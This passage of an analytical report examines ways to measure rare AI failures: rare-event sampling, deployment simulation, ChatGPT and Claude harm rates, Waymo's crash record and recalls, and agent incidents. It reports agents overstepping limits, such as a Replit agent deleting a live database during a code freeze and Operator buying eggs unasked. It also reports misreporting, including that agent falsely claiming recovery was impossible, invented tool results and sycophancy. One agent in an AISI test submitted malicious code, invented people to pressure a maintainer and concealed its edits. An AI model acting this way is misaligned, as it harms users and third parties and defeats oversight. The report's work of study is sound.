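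The method was tested on five open models, the largest of which, Phi-4, is still small by current standards. It matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattering the user and making up facts, two failures that can occur even when the question is harmless. It reduced the number of answers needed by the largest factor where these failures were rarest.

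The comparison is weak for the rarest failures, which matter most here. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 directly sampled answers per query. A query with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would produce only about ten failures in that sample. They left out queries with no failures in the sample, so nothing confirms the estimates far below one in 10,000, some of which are as low as five in a trillion.

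The estimated chance of a harmful answer also depends heavily on how the request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording. The highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect of an ordinary rewording, but in direct sampling, the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner. A precise failure rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will fail when thousands of users ask for the same thing in their own words.

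To cover many queries, Angell and colleagues combined their estimates with extreme value theory, as Jones and colleagues had suggested. Estimates for 30% of the reworded requests predicted the worst risk among the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, since the second group was only 2.3 times as large and the random split would have put rewordings of the same request in both groups.

Most of these results would be hard to extend to agents. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models usually don't have, and an automatic judge that can recognise the failure. The experiments covered only single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering. Angell and colleagues show how to extend the formula to longer conversations by multiplying the importance weights for each turn, but they haven't tested this. If the original model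 were 10% less likely than the altered one to take each step of a 100-step task, the importance weight for the whole task would be 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. A few unusual runs could then dominate the estimate.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Both methods need a set of queries, and their forecasts are reliable only to the extent that those queries match real use. Williams and colleagues use real conversations, in a method they call deployment simulation. They take a random sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.

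An automatic grader then checks each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looks for new ones. The share of replies showing each kind is the forecast for the new model. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of its real conversations, so anyone with access to the data can check the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software. The forecasts therefore apply least to these settings, where people are most likely to give an agent serious work.

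OpenAI already had a set of challenging prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Error rates on these prompts don't represent average use, as OpenAI warns in GPT-5.4's system card, the safety document published with the model. GPT-5.4 gave unacceptable replies to 21% of the challenging prompts about harassment, but the graders found harassment in only 0.06% of its replies in real use.

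Williams and colleagues first tested whether each method could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common from one model to the next. In 13 cases of disallowed content, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts had drawn no failures from any model and so gave no direction. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, deployment simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

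Developers could also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that deployment simulation would predict better than this assumption for GPT-5.4, but the results did not support it (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Simulation forecast | Previous model's rate | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
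|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting facts as true while its reasoning indicates otherwise | 127 | 268 | 322 |
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 198 | 65 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 25 | 18 | 39 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11 | 35 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 11 | 13 | 32 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 23 | 45 | 18 |
| Extremist content | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

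The simulation came closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure. These included 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. The simulation is thus most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, although developers don't know beforehand where this will happen. The registered test gave the most weight to common failures, so a few kinds largely determined its result. The simulation did far better on invented tool results and far worse on false facts.

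The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It was 21 times more common than the simulation predicted, whereas assuming no change from the previous model would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. As with most of the largest errors, the main cause appears to have been that the simulation imitated the real product imperfectly. Williams and colleagues measured the effect of this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the actual rates. They estimate that with a perfect imitation, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

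Most of the forecasts were much closer than this. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, though the largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. That median is very good compared with extrapolation, but deployment simulation is an easier task because it measures failures common enough to appear in the sample.

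The simulation is also hard for models to recognise as a test. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, but nearly all of those from conventional tests.

### Failures below the limit of detection

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure misbehaviour rarer than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no failures. In the running example, failures at that rate would still happen 250 times a day.

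Sheahan and Carroll (2026) explain in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that, by the rule of three, a failure needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000 replies. Only a larger or better-targeted sample would lower this limit, so making the simulation more realistic would not change it.

New kinds of misbehaviour have to be more common still to be detected, because one odd reply among hundreds of thousands is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would recognise any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and they wanted a 95% chance of catching all new kinds if there were up to ten. With about 700,000 conversations, each kind would have to appear about 20 times on average, or once in 35,000 replies. Their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kinds.

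Little evidence supports the assumption that the audit misses nothing above that threshold. The main evidence is that an audit of simulated conversations would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But calculator hacking was relatively common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran this audit.

### Agents that use tools

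Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can use tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files, websites and other software that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model use the real tools could cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. They tried this with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex. The simulating model had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool results. It could also look things up through read-only connections.

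A third model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. Without the extra information, the simulated run passed for the real one only 11.6% of the time. With it, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own work, it also misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real runs.

These results are encouraging, but Williams and colleagues note that the original run is less helpful to the simulation when the new model takes a substantially different path. If an agent tries something its predecessor never did, the model simulating the tools has to guess what would have happened. The comparison with real use covered only GPT-5.4 replaying its own runs. For GPT-5.5, the paper gives forecasts without a later check. OpenAI has nevertheless begun to use the general approach in its release documents, including the GPT-5.5 system card, which gives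 estimated rates of disallowed content in representative conversations.

Outside researchers can't normally see private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the forecasting with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Although these were two to three years old, the forecasts were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Old chats are evidently much less useful for predicting how a model will behave as an agent than for predicting what it will say in conversation.

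### What each method can reach

The three methods answer different questions, and each depends on something that the developer can only partly check:

| Method | What it estimates | What has to be true | How far studies have checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | The risk of the worst queries in a large set | The test includes the riskiest kinds of query, and the line stays straight | Up to 1,000 times the size of the test |
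| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | The failure rate for one fixed query | The altered model produces every important kind of failure, and the judge recognises it | Down to about one in 10,000 answers |
| Deployment simulation (Williams and colleagues) | The share of all replies with a given failure | Future conversations resemble recent ones, and the simulation resembles the product | Down to about one in 200,000 messages |

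The one-in-a-million failure in the running example is near or beyond the limit of what each method can estimate. A developer with 10,000 test tasks would have to extrapolate to 5,000 times as many tasks to cover one day of use, and to 1.8 million times as many to cover a year. Importance sampling could measure the failure if it were a random slip on a known task, but would miss it if it came from a task nobody had tried. A simulation that replayed a million conversations would have a 63% chance of showing the failure at least once, and an automatic audit would probably not notice a single case.

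Combining the methods could make them useful in more cases. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which failures seem likely, then reweighting the results as in importance sampling. A developer could also measure elicitation probabilities on real conversations and extrapolate from those, so that the forecast would at least be based on realistic queries. Neither approach would help much with a failure that depends on a new ability, such as an agent's first access to a company's payment system, because earlier conversations would not include it.

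## Observation after release: chat assistants and driverless cars

After release, a developer can count a product's failures instead of forecasting them. Chat assistants and driverless cars are now used enough for these counts to be informative. Chat assistants mostly talk rather than act, but they have more users than any other AI product. Driverless cars are full agents, and police officers, insurers and bystanders can often record evidence of their failures.

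As with the absent partners in the cooking game, the number of failures depends on how often a hard situation arises and how often the system then handles it badly. People in crisis will use a product with a billion users every day, however well its developer designed it, so a large number of such conversations is not in itself evidence of failure.

### People in crisis on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% seem unusually attached to ChatGPT, and some users fall into more than one of these groups.

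ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. From this, The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal intent and 560,000 of psychosis or mania. If the shares have stayed the same, the numbers for the 1.2 billion weekly users of 2026 are about 1.8 million and 840,000.

The number of people affected over a year is much less certain. The yearly share is 0.15% if the same people show signs of suicidal intent every week, and nearly 8% if they are different people each week.

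An automated system flags these conversations, and OpenAI warns that small differences in how such rare events are measured can change the results a lot. Suppose OpenAI is right in estimating that 100 in every million messages show signs of psychosis or mania. A grader that catches 90 of them, but also flags one in 10,000 of the other messages, will flag about 190 per million. More than half of the flags will be wrong, and a developer who simply counted them would report nearly twice the true rate.

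### From hard conversations to bad replies

OpenAI also measured how often ChatGPT's replies fell short of its guidelines for these situations, before and after an update to GPT-5 in October 2025:

| Situation | Share of messages | Fall in substandard replies in real use | Substandard replies in a hard test, before and after | Fall according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 0.01% | 65% | 73% to 8% | 39% |
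| Suicide and self-harm | 0.05% | 65% | 23% to 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.03% | 80% | 50% to 3% | 42% |

Automated graders produced the hard-test results, and presumably the estimates for real use. The last column comes from clinicians, who reviewed more than 1,800 replies. Their figures are lower, but they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o rather than with the previous version of GPT-5. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, so there is no precise standard for checking an automated grader.

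The October 2025 figures give only the fall in the rate of substandard replies in real use, not the rate itself. A fall of 65% could be from 30% to about 10%, or from 0.3% to about 0.1%. The hard test does give a failure rate, 9%, which would mean 108,000 of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal intent each week. But OpenAI chose the test conversations, like the challenging prompts in the previous section, because they were likely to go wrong, so the rate in real use may be lower. At 1%, the number would be 12,000 people. Both calculations count one reply per person, although someone in a long conversation may receive dozens, any of which could be substandard.

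The deployment simulation study described in the previous section gives a later and more direct figure. After GPT-5.4's release, automated graders found unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies, or 37,000 per billion. That is about 7% of the rate at which messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts in 2025 (about 50 in every 100,000), but it doesn't establish that 7% of those messages get an unsafe reply.

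The same division for emotional reliance shows why this method is unreliable. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional dependence in 32 of every 100,000 replies, and about 30 of every 100,000 messages showed signs of attachment in 2025. Dividing the first figure by the second would give a failure rate of 107%, which is impossible. The two figures cover different months and probably use different definitions, and ChatGPT may also encourage dependence in people who have shown no sign of it. A developer who wants to know how often the assistant handles a hard situation badly would have to identify the situations and grade the replies in the same sample of conversations.

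Relative figures are still useful for judging whether an improvement has kept up with growth. Weekly users grew by half between the two dates, so if nothing else changed, a 65% fall in the rate of substandard replies would have cut their number by nearly half.

### Conversations that may weaken a user's judgement

Chat assistants can also do harm when nobody is in crisis. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for ones that could distort users' beliefs, moral judgments or actions.

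One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. A severe distortion of beliefs, in which the assistant confirms a delusion or invents information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Severe ratings for moral judgements and actions were rarer, but still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

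Sharma and colleagues separately rated users' vulnerability and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. Dividing the rate of confirmed delusions by this rate would again not show how often Claude handles vulnerable users badly, because Claude can also confirm the false beliefs of people who are not especially vulnerable. The rating for actions mixes the user's situation with Claude's handling of it, because a conversation counts as severe if the user hands over many decisions, which describes the user's behaviour at least as much as Claude's.

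Most of these ratings concern the potential for harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of an action at odds with the user's own values appeared in 0.018%. For instance, some users sent a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably lower bounds, because people who regret something later may never return to the conversation to mention it. Most users who had adopted a false belief continued to believe it, so they saw no problem to report.

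The grader's errors could make the rates too high or too low. The published range for distorted beliefs, 0.045% to 0.052%, reflects only sampling variation. In a validation test, over 95% of the grader's ratings were within one level of a human's, but one level is the difference between moderate and severe. About 7,200 conversations were rated as having moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, about 1,100 of them severe. If the grader wrongly rated a tenth of the moderate conversations as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the severe ratings.

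The risk also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle received at least one rating of moderate or higher, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

Users' ratings would not have revealed the problem, and a developer who waited for complaints would have heard little about it. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average.

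### Waymo's crash record

Crashes are easier to recognise than distorted beliefs. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, except in the last row, which uses the national death rate for 2013 from Kalra and Paddock's study.

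| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Difference | Distance in which human drivers would have ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer | 2.7 million miles |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer | 6.2 million miles |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer | 48 million miles |
| Death | no separate figure | about 3 | unknown | about 920 million miles |

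The last column shows why evidence about minor crashes comes first. In March 2026, Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a fleet needs five days to cover the distance in the first row, 12 weeks to cover the distance for serious injuries, and more than four years to cover the distance for deaths.

The published studies followed this order. Researchers at Waymo made their first peer-reviewed comparison after 7.1 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had about 27 injury crashes but only one or two serious ones. The Verge Today reported that Waymo then put its injury crash rate 85% below the human rate. After 38 times as much driving, the figure is 82%, so the early estimate has held up well. A second peer-reviewed comparison, after 56.7 million miles, included enough crashes to separate them by type.

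The evidence on serious injuries is now strong, even though it depends on only three crashes. If Waymo was lucky, its true rate might be about nine crashes over this distance, which would still be 85% below the expected 58. The evidence for single cities is weaker. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in both Austin and Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about four in Austin and two in Atlanta. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having no serious crashes in Atlanta.

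Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to test whether its cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Its total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed if there were no deaths, but a single death would raise the requirement to over 400 million. The national death rate is also a poor standard for taxis on city streets, because it includes freeways and country roads.

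### The human benchmark

The comparison depends as much on the estimate for human drivers as on Waymo's own record. That estimate is based on police reports, and drivers don't report every crash. Waymo therefore assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported and raises their crash rate to account for this. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those comparisons.

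Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark for where in a city its cars drive, because crashes are more common in dense districts. The adjusted rates for human drivers range from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.56 and 0.67, so its larger advantage in San Francisco comes almost entirely from the higher benchmark there. Even if human drivers in San Francisco crashed as rarely as those in Phoenix, Waymo's rate there would still be 66% lower than theirs. Errors in the benchmark could change the size of the advantage a lot, but they would have to be very large to remove it.

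The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, independently checked Waymo's results. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers reviewed 736 crashes of automated vehicles from several companies and judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. On this basis, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

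The IIHS results for individual cities were less favorable. Waymo's crash rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, though Austin had few crashes. Waymo's own comparison for San Francisco shows 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures are compatible because the IIHS also counted crashes without injuries, but anyone quoting a single percentage should specify the kind of crash and the city.

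Insurance claims give a third comparison, which doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied 25 million miles of driving by Waymo's cars and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than with human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The choice of comparison group therefore made little difference, although neither group was limited to sober and attentive drivers.

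Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). This could lower its injury figures, because an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone involved, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard. Crashes in which airbags opened fell by the same percentage as injury crashes, so empty cars probably explain little of the drop in injuries.

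A more serious limitation is that Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car. If one of its cars stopped in an awkward place and two other vehicles collided while avoiding it, the crash would not count. The human figures follow the same rule, so the comparison is fair, but neither rate measures all the harm a car can cause.

The figures also combine every software version since the service began. Waymo explains that dividing the miles into smaller groups would make the results less certain. Because the versions are combined, the average could stay excellent even if the latest version were worse than the previous one in a particular situation.

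The IIHS could not calculate comparable crash rates for other companies. Of the crashes that people would probably have reported, 50 involved Cruise and 10 involved Zoox, but neither company published its mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. The IIHS concludes that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

### Stopped school buses

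Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a collision. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing the road. In 2025, some of Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for school buses but then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety. The cars had long had features meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a software update changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car moved off. Moving out of the way works well around a city bus but is dangerous when children are leaving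 a school bus.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the faulty software release |
| Mid-September | The release reaches the fleet broadly |
| 22 September | First known case |
| October | Engineers find the cause, and NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on an urgent repair |
| 5 to 17 November | The repair reaches all 3,067 cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
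| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a new inquiry into whether the repair worked |

Because Waymo owns the cars and can update them remotely, the repair reached the whole fleet in 12 days, more than three weeks before Waymo filed the recall. Finding the fault took longer, and 56 days passed between the first known case and the last repair. The same central control had also spread the fault to every car. Waymo had run the new release for several weeks before deploying it broadly, but this limited use gave no warning because the first case Waymo knows of came after the broad deployment.

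Whether the repair worked mattered more than how quickly Waymo made it. Austin's school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. Five came after Waymo had assured the district in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Delays in updating the cars may explain some of these cases, but not the later ones. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the cases came after Waymo had repaired every car.

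The new inquiry does not mean that the repair failed, since the later cases may have a cause that the repair did not address. A remote operator seems to have contributed to at least one of them. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes a car that stopped behind a bus in Austin, got help from an operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the stop arms were still out. Remote assistance is meant for unusual situations like this, but operators can make mistakes too.

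Nobody outside the company and the regulator can calculate the failure rate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the regulator's published summary keeps the total number of cases confidential. The public record also doesn't show how many stopped buses the cars have met. In 2025, Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025), but outsiders can't check this without both numbers.

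Waymo also says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car receives a citation only if somebody notices and reports the violation.

### Closed freeways

Other recalls followed as the fleet grew and drove in new places. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some had driven past signs for closed ramps and entered freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*; Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

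The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes eight cases of cars entering closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In another incident, a car drove onto the shoulder to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the country. It recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice, once for the freeway fault and once for failing to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. Waymo had dealt with one of the two faults before filing the recalls and was still working on the other.

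None of the closed-lane cases caused a collision or an injury. They also don't contradict Waymo's excellent crash record, because it covers only ordinary streets. Waymo left out freeways because it had driven too few miles on them for a statistical comparison. A company can have very little evidence about a new setting even after collecting hundreds of millions of miles of good evidence in another.

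Both faults involve roadworks or police officers directing traffic, which a test driver could easily imagine. Waymo presumably tested for these situations in some form, but observation after release revealed the particular combinations that went wrong, such as a moving line of police cars with an apparently free shoulder beside it.

### Failures that observation misses

A failure is counted only if somebody recognises it. A bent bumper is hard to miss, but a person who ends a relationship because Claude called the partner a narcissist may believe for years that the advice was good. Chat logs help little because they end when the user closes the conversation. Driverless cars record their surroundings, so Waymo could identify the first school-bus case through its own monitoring, without a citation or a complaint. Most software agents also log their actions, but somebody still has to decide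 which of millions of ordinary-looking actions were wrong.

Causes are harder to establish than rates. Human drivers on the same streets give at least a rough idea of what would have happened without Waymo, but chat assistants have no obvious comparison group. Someone who discusses suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT might otherwise have called a friend, searched the web or told nobody, and these alternatives carry very different risks. The 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate may include some whom ChatGPT helped and some whom it harmed, and the estimate doesn't separate them.

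Trends over time also do not show whether a new model caused a change. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, which coincided with the release of two new Claude models. But they do not attribute the increase to the models, because the mix of people who send feedback may have changed and users may have come to trust AI more. A developer could better test a model's effect by randomly assigning users to one of two versions and comparing the results, at least for effects that show up in the conversations.

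A kind of failure that has never occurred in Waymo's 271.3 million miles could still happen up to about twice a year. The rule of three puts its rate below about one in 90 million miles, and the cars drive 4 million miles a week. This limit assumes that the software and the streets stay the same, but the school-bus fault arrived with an update and the closed-lane cases came from a new kind of road.

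The main drawback of this kind of evidence is that people suffer the failures before anyone can count them. In the school-bus case, Waymo knows of 12 citations from the weeks before the repair was complete. The number would grow with the fleet. Claims Journal mentions reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars, and with that many, the same fault and delay would have led to about 78 citations. Unlike the passengers, the children crossing in front of the buses had not chosen to take the risk of a driverless car.

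Developers can reduce this harm by withdrawing a system from situations where it fails, even before they understand why. When Waymo stopped driving on freeways, it immediately ended the risk to construction workers there, although it had no lasting fix. A year earlier, the Austin school district had similarly asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads when children travel to and from school.

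## Incident reports: how the setting decides what a failure costs

Waymo made its cars safer by taking them off freeways, which changed their setting rather than their software. Such effects are hard to see in failure counts, because these give every failure the same weight. Detailed reports of single incidents are more useful because they describe what the agent could do and what constrained it.

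### A deleted database and a dozen eggs

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a platform where people create software by describing what they want. The app was for SaaStr, the software business community he founded. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nothing was supposed to change, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

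Replit was built for making changes, so an order to change nothing was unusual, and the platform had no way to enforce it. Lemkin's experimental version of the app also shared a database with the live one, so a mistaken command during an experiment could destroy business records. He had assumed the two databases were separate.

Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually after the agent told him it could not restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said, in a statement that The Stack quotes, that the company had backups and could restore a whole project with one click. Because of the backups, this failure did fairly little harm. But the agent's false statement could have made the loss permanent, because a user who believes the data is gone may never try to restore it.

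SaaStr and Fortune both repeat the agent's explanation that it panicked when its database queries returned nothing. This explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because the agent gave it afterwards in response to Lemkin's questions, and what the agent told him about recovery was wrong.

Replit responded by changing the agent's permissions. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. Changes to the structure of the development database still reach the live one when the user publishes the app, but Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. An agent that ignored a freeze today would probably destroy only test data.

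OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf, also ignored a limit on what it was allowed to do. In early 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave it his address and his logins for grocery delivery services, and asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought the eggs without asking. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* lists the bill as $31.43.

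Fowler's request was ordinary, but he wanted a search and his words could also have introduced an order. According to OpenAI's system card for Operator, the agent was supposed to guard against this by asking for confirmation before critical actions. OpenAI told the newspaper that Operator had made a mistake and that it "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The harm was small because eggs are cheap, but if Operator had had a login for a travel site, the same mistake could have cost Fowler thousands of dollars.

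According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, the system card reports that without confirmations, Operator made mistakes on 13% of standard tasks and serious mistakes, such as emailing the wrong person, on 5%. Confirmations cut both rates by 90%, which would still leave a serious mistake in about one task in 200. The egg purchase shows that some mistakes remain because Operator itself decided when to ask, so if it misunderstood a task, it could also fail to ask for confirmation. A bank that asks the customer to approve each payment would not have this weakness.

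### A car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it, reaching 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact and had lost track of the pedestrian. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, since a car that stays in traffic can cause another crash. It was terrible in this case only because the pedestrian was under the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

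Very little limited the harm. The car was moving slowly and soon stopped again, but the manoeuvre took only seconds, too little time for a remote operator to understand the situation and intervene. Nobody could reverse the injury, and the woman had never agreed to any risk from the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and the company then halted its driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars, but these measures protected only other people.

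A company's first account of an incident is not enough to judge its severity, even when the company has video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging, while Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video but had not pointed out the dragging, and that a poor internet connection had probably interfered with playback. In 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash with NHTSA.

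### An update for everyone

A fault in Cruise's self-driving cars injured one person before the company stopped them. A fault in a chat assistant can reach far more people in the same time, though it usually harms each of them less.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, encourage their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI, it had begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway and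 later called this the wrong decision.

The unusual element here was the user. Excessive praise for a poem does little harm, but it is dangerous when someone asks about giving up psychiatric medication. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI estimated later that year that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the same share applied in the week of the update, about 350,000 such people used ChatGPT that week. This only roughly measures how many vulnerable people the update could have reached, and nobody has published a count of those it harmed.

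OpenAI's central control of the model limited how long the fault lasted, though it had also spread the fault, as at Waymo. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. But whether a conversational agent's failure can be undone depends mostly on what the user did next. Restoring the old model did nothing for anyone who had already quit a job or stopped a treatment with the faulty version's encouragement.

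### A test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caused an incident of its own in July 2026. It had asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, a cybersecurity exercise it ran 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents acted against real people and organisations in ten of those runs, nine of which involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

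In the most serious run, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless.

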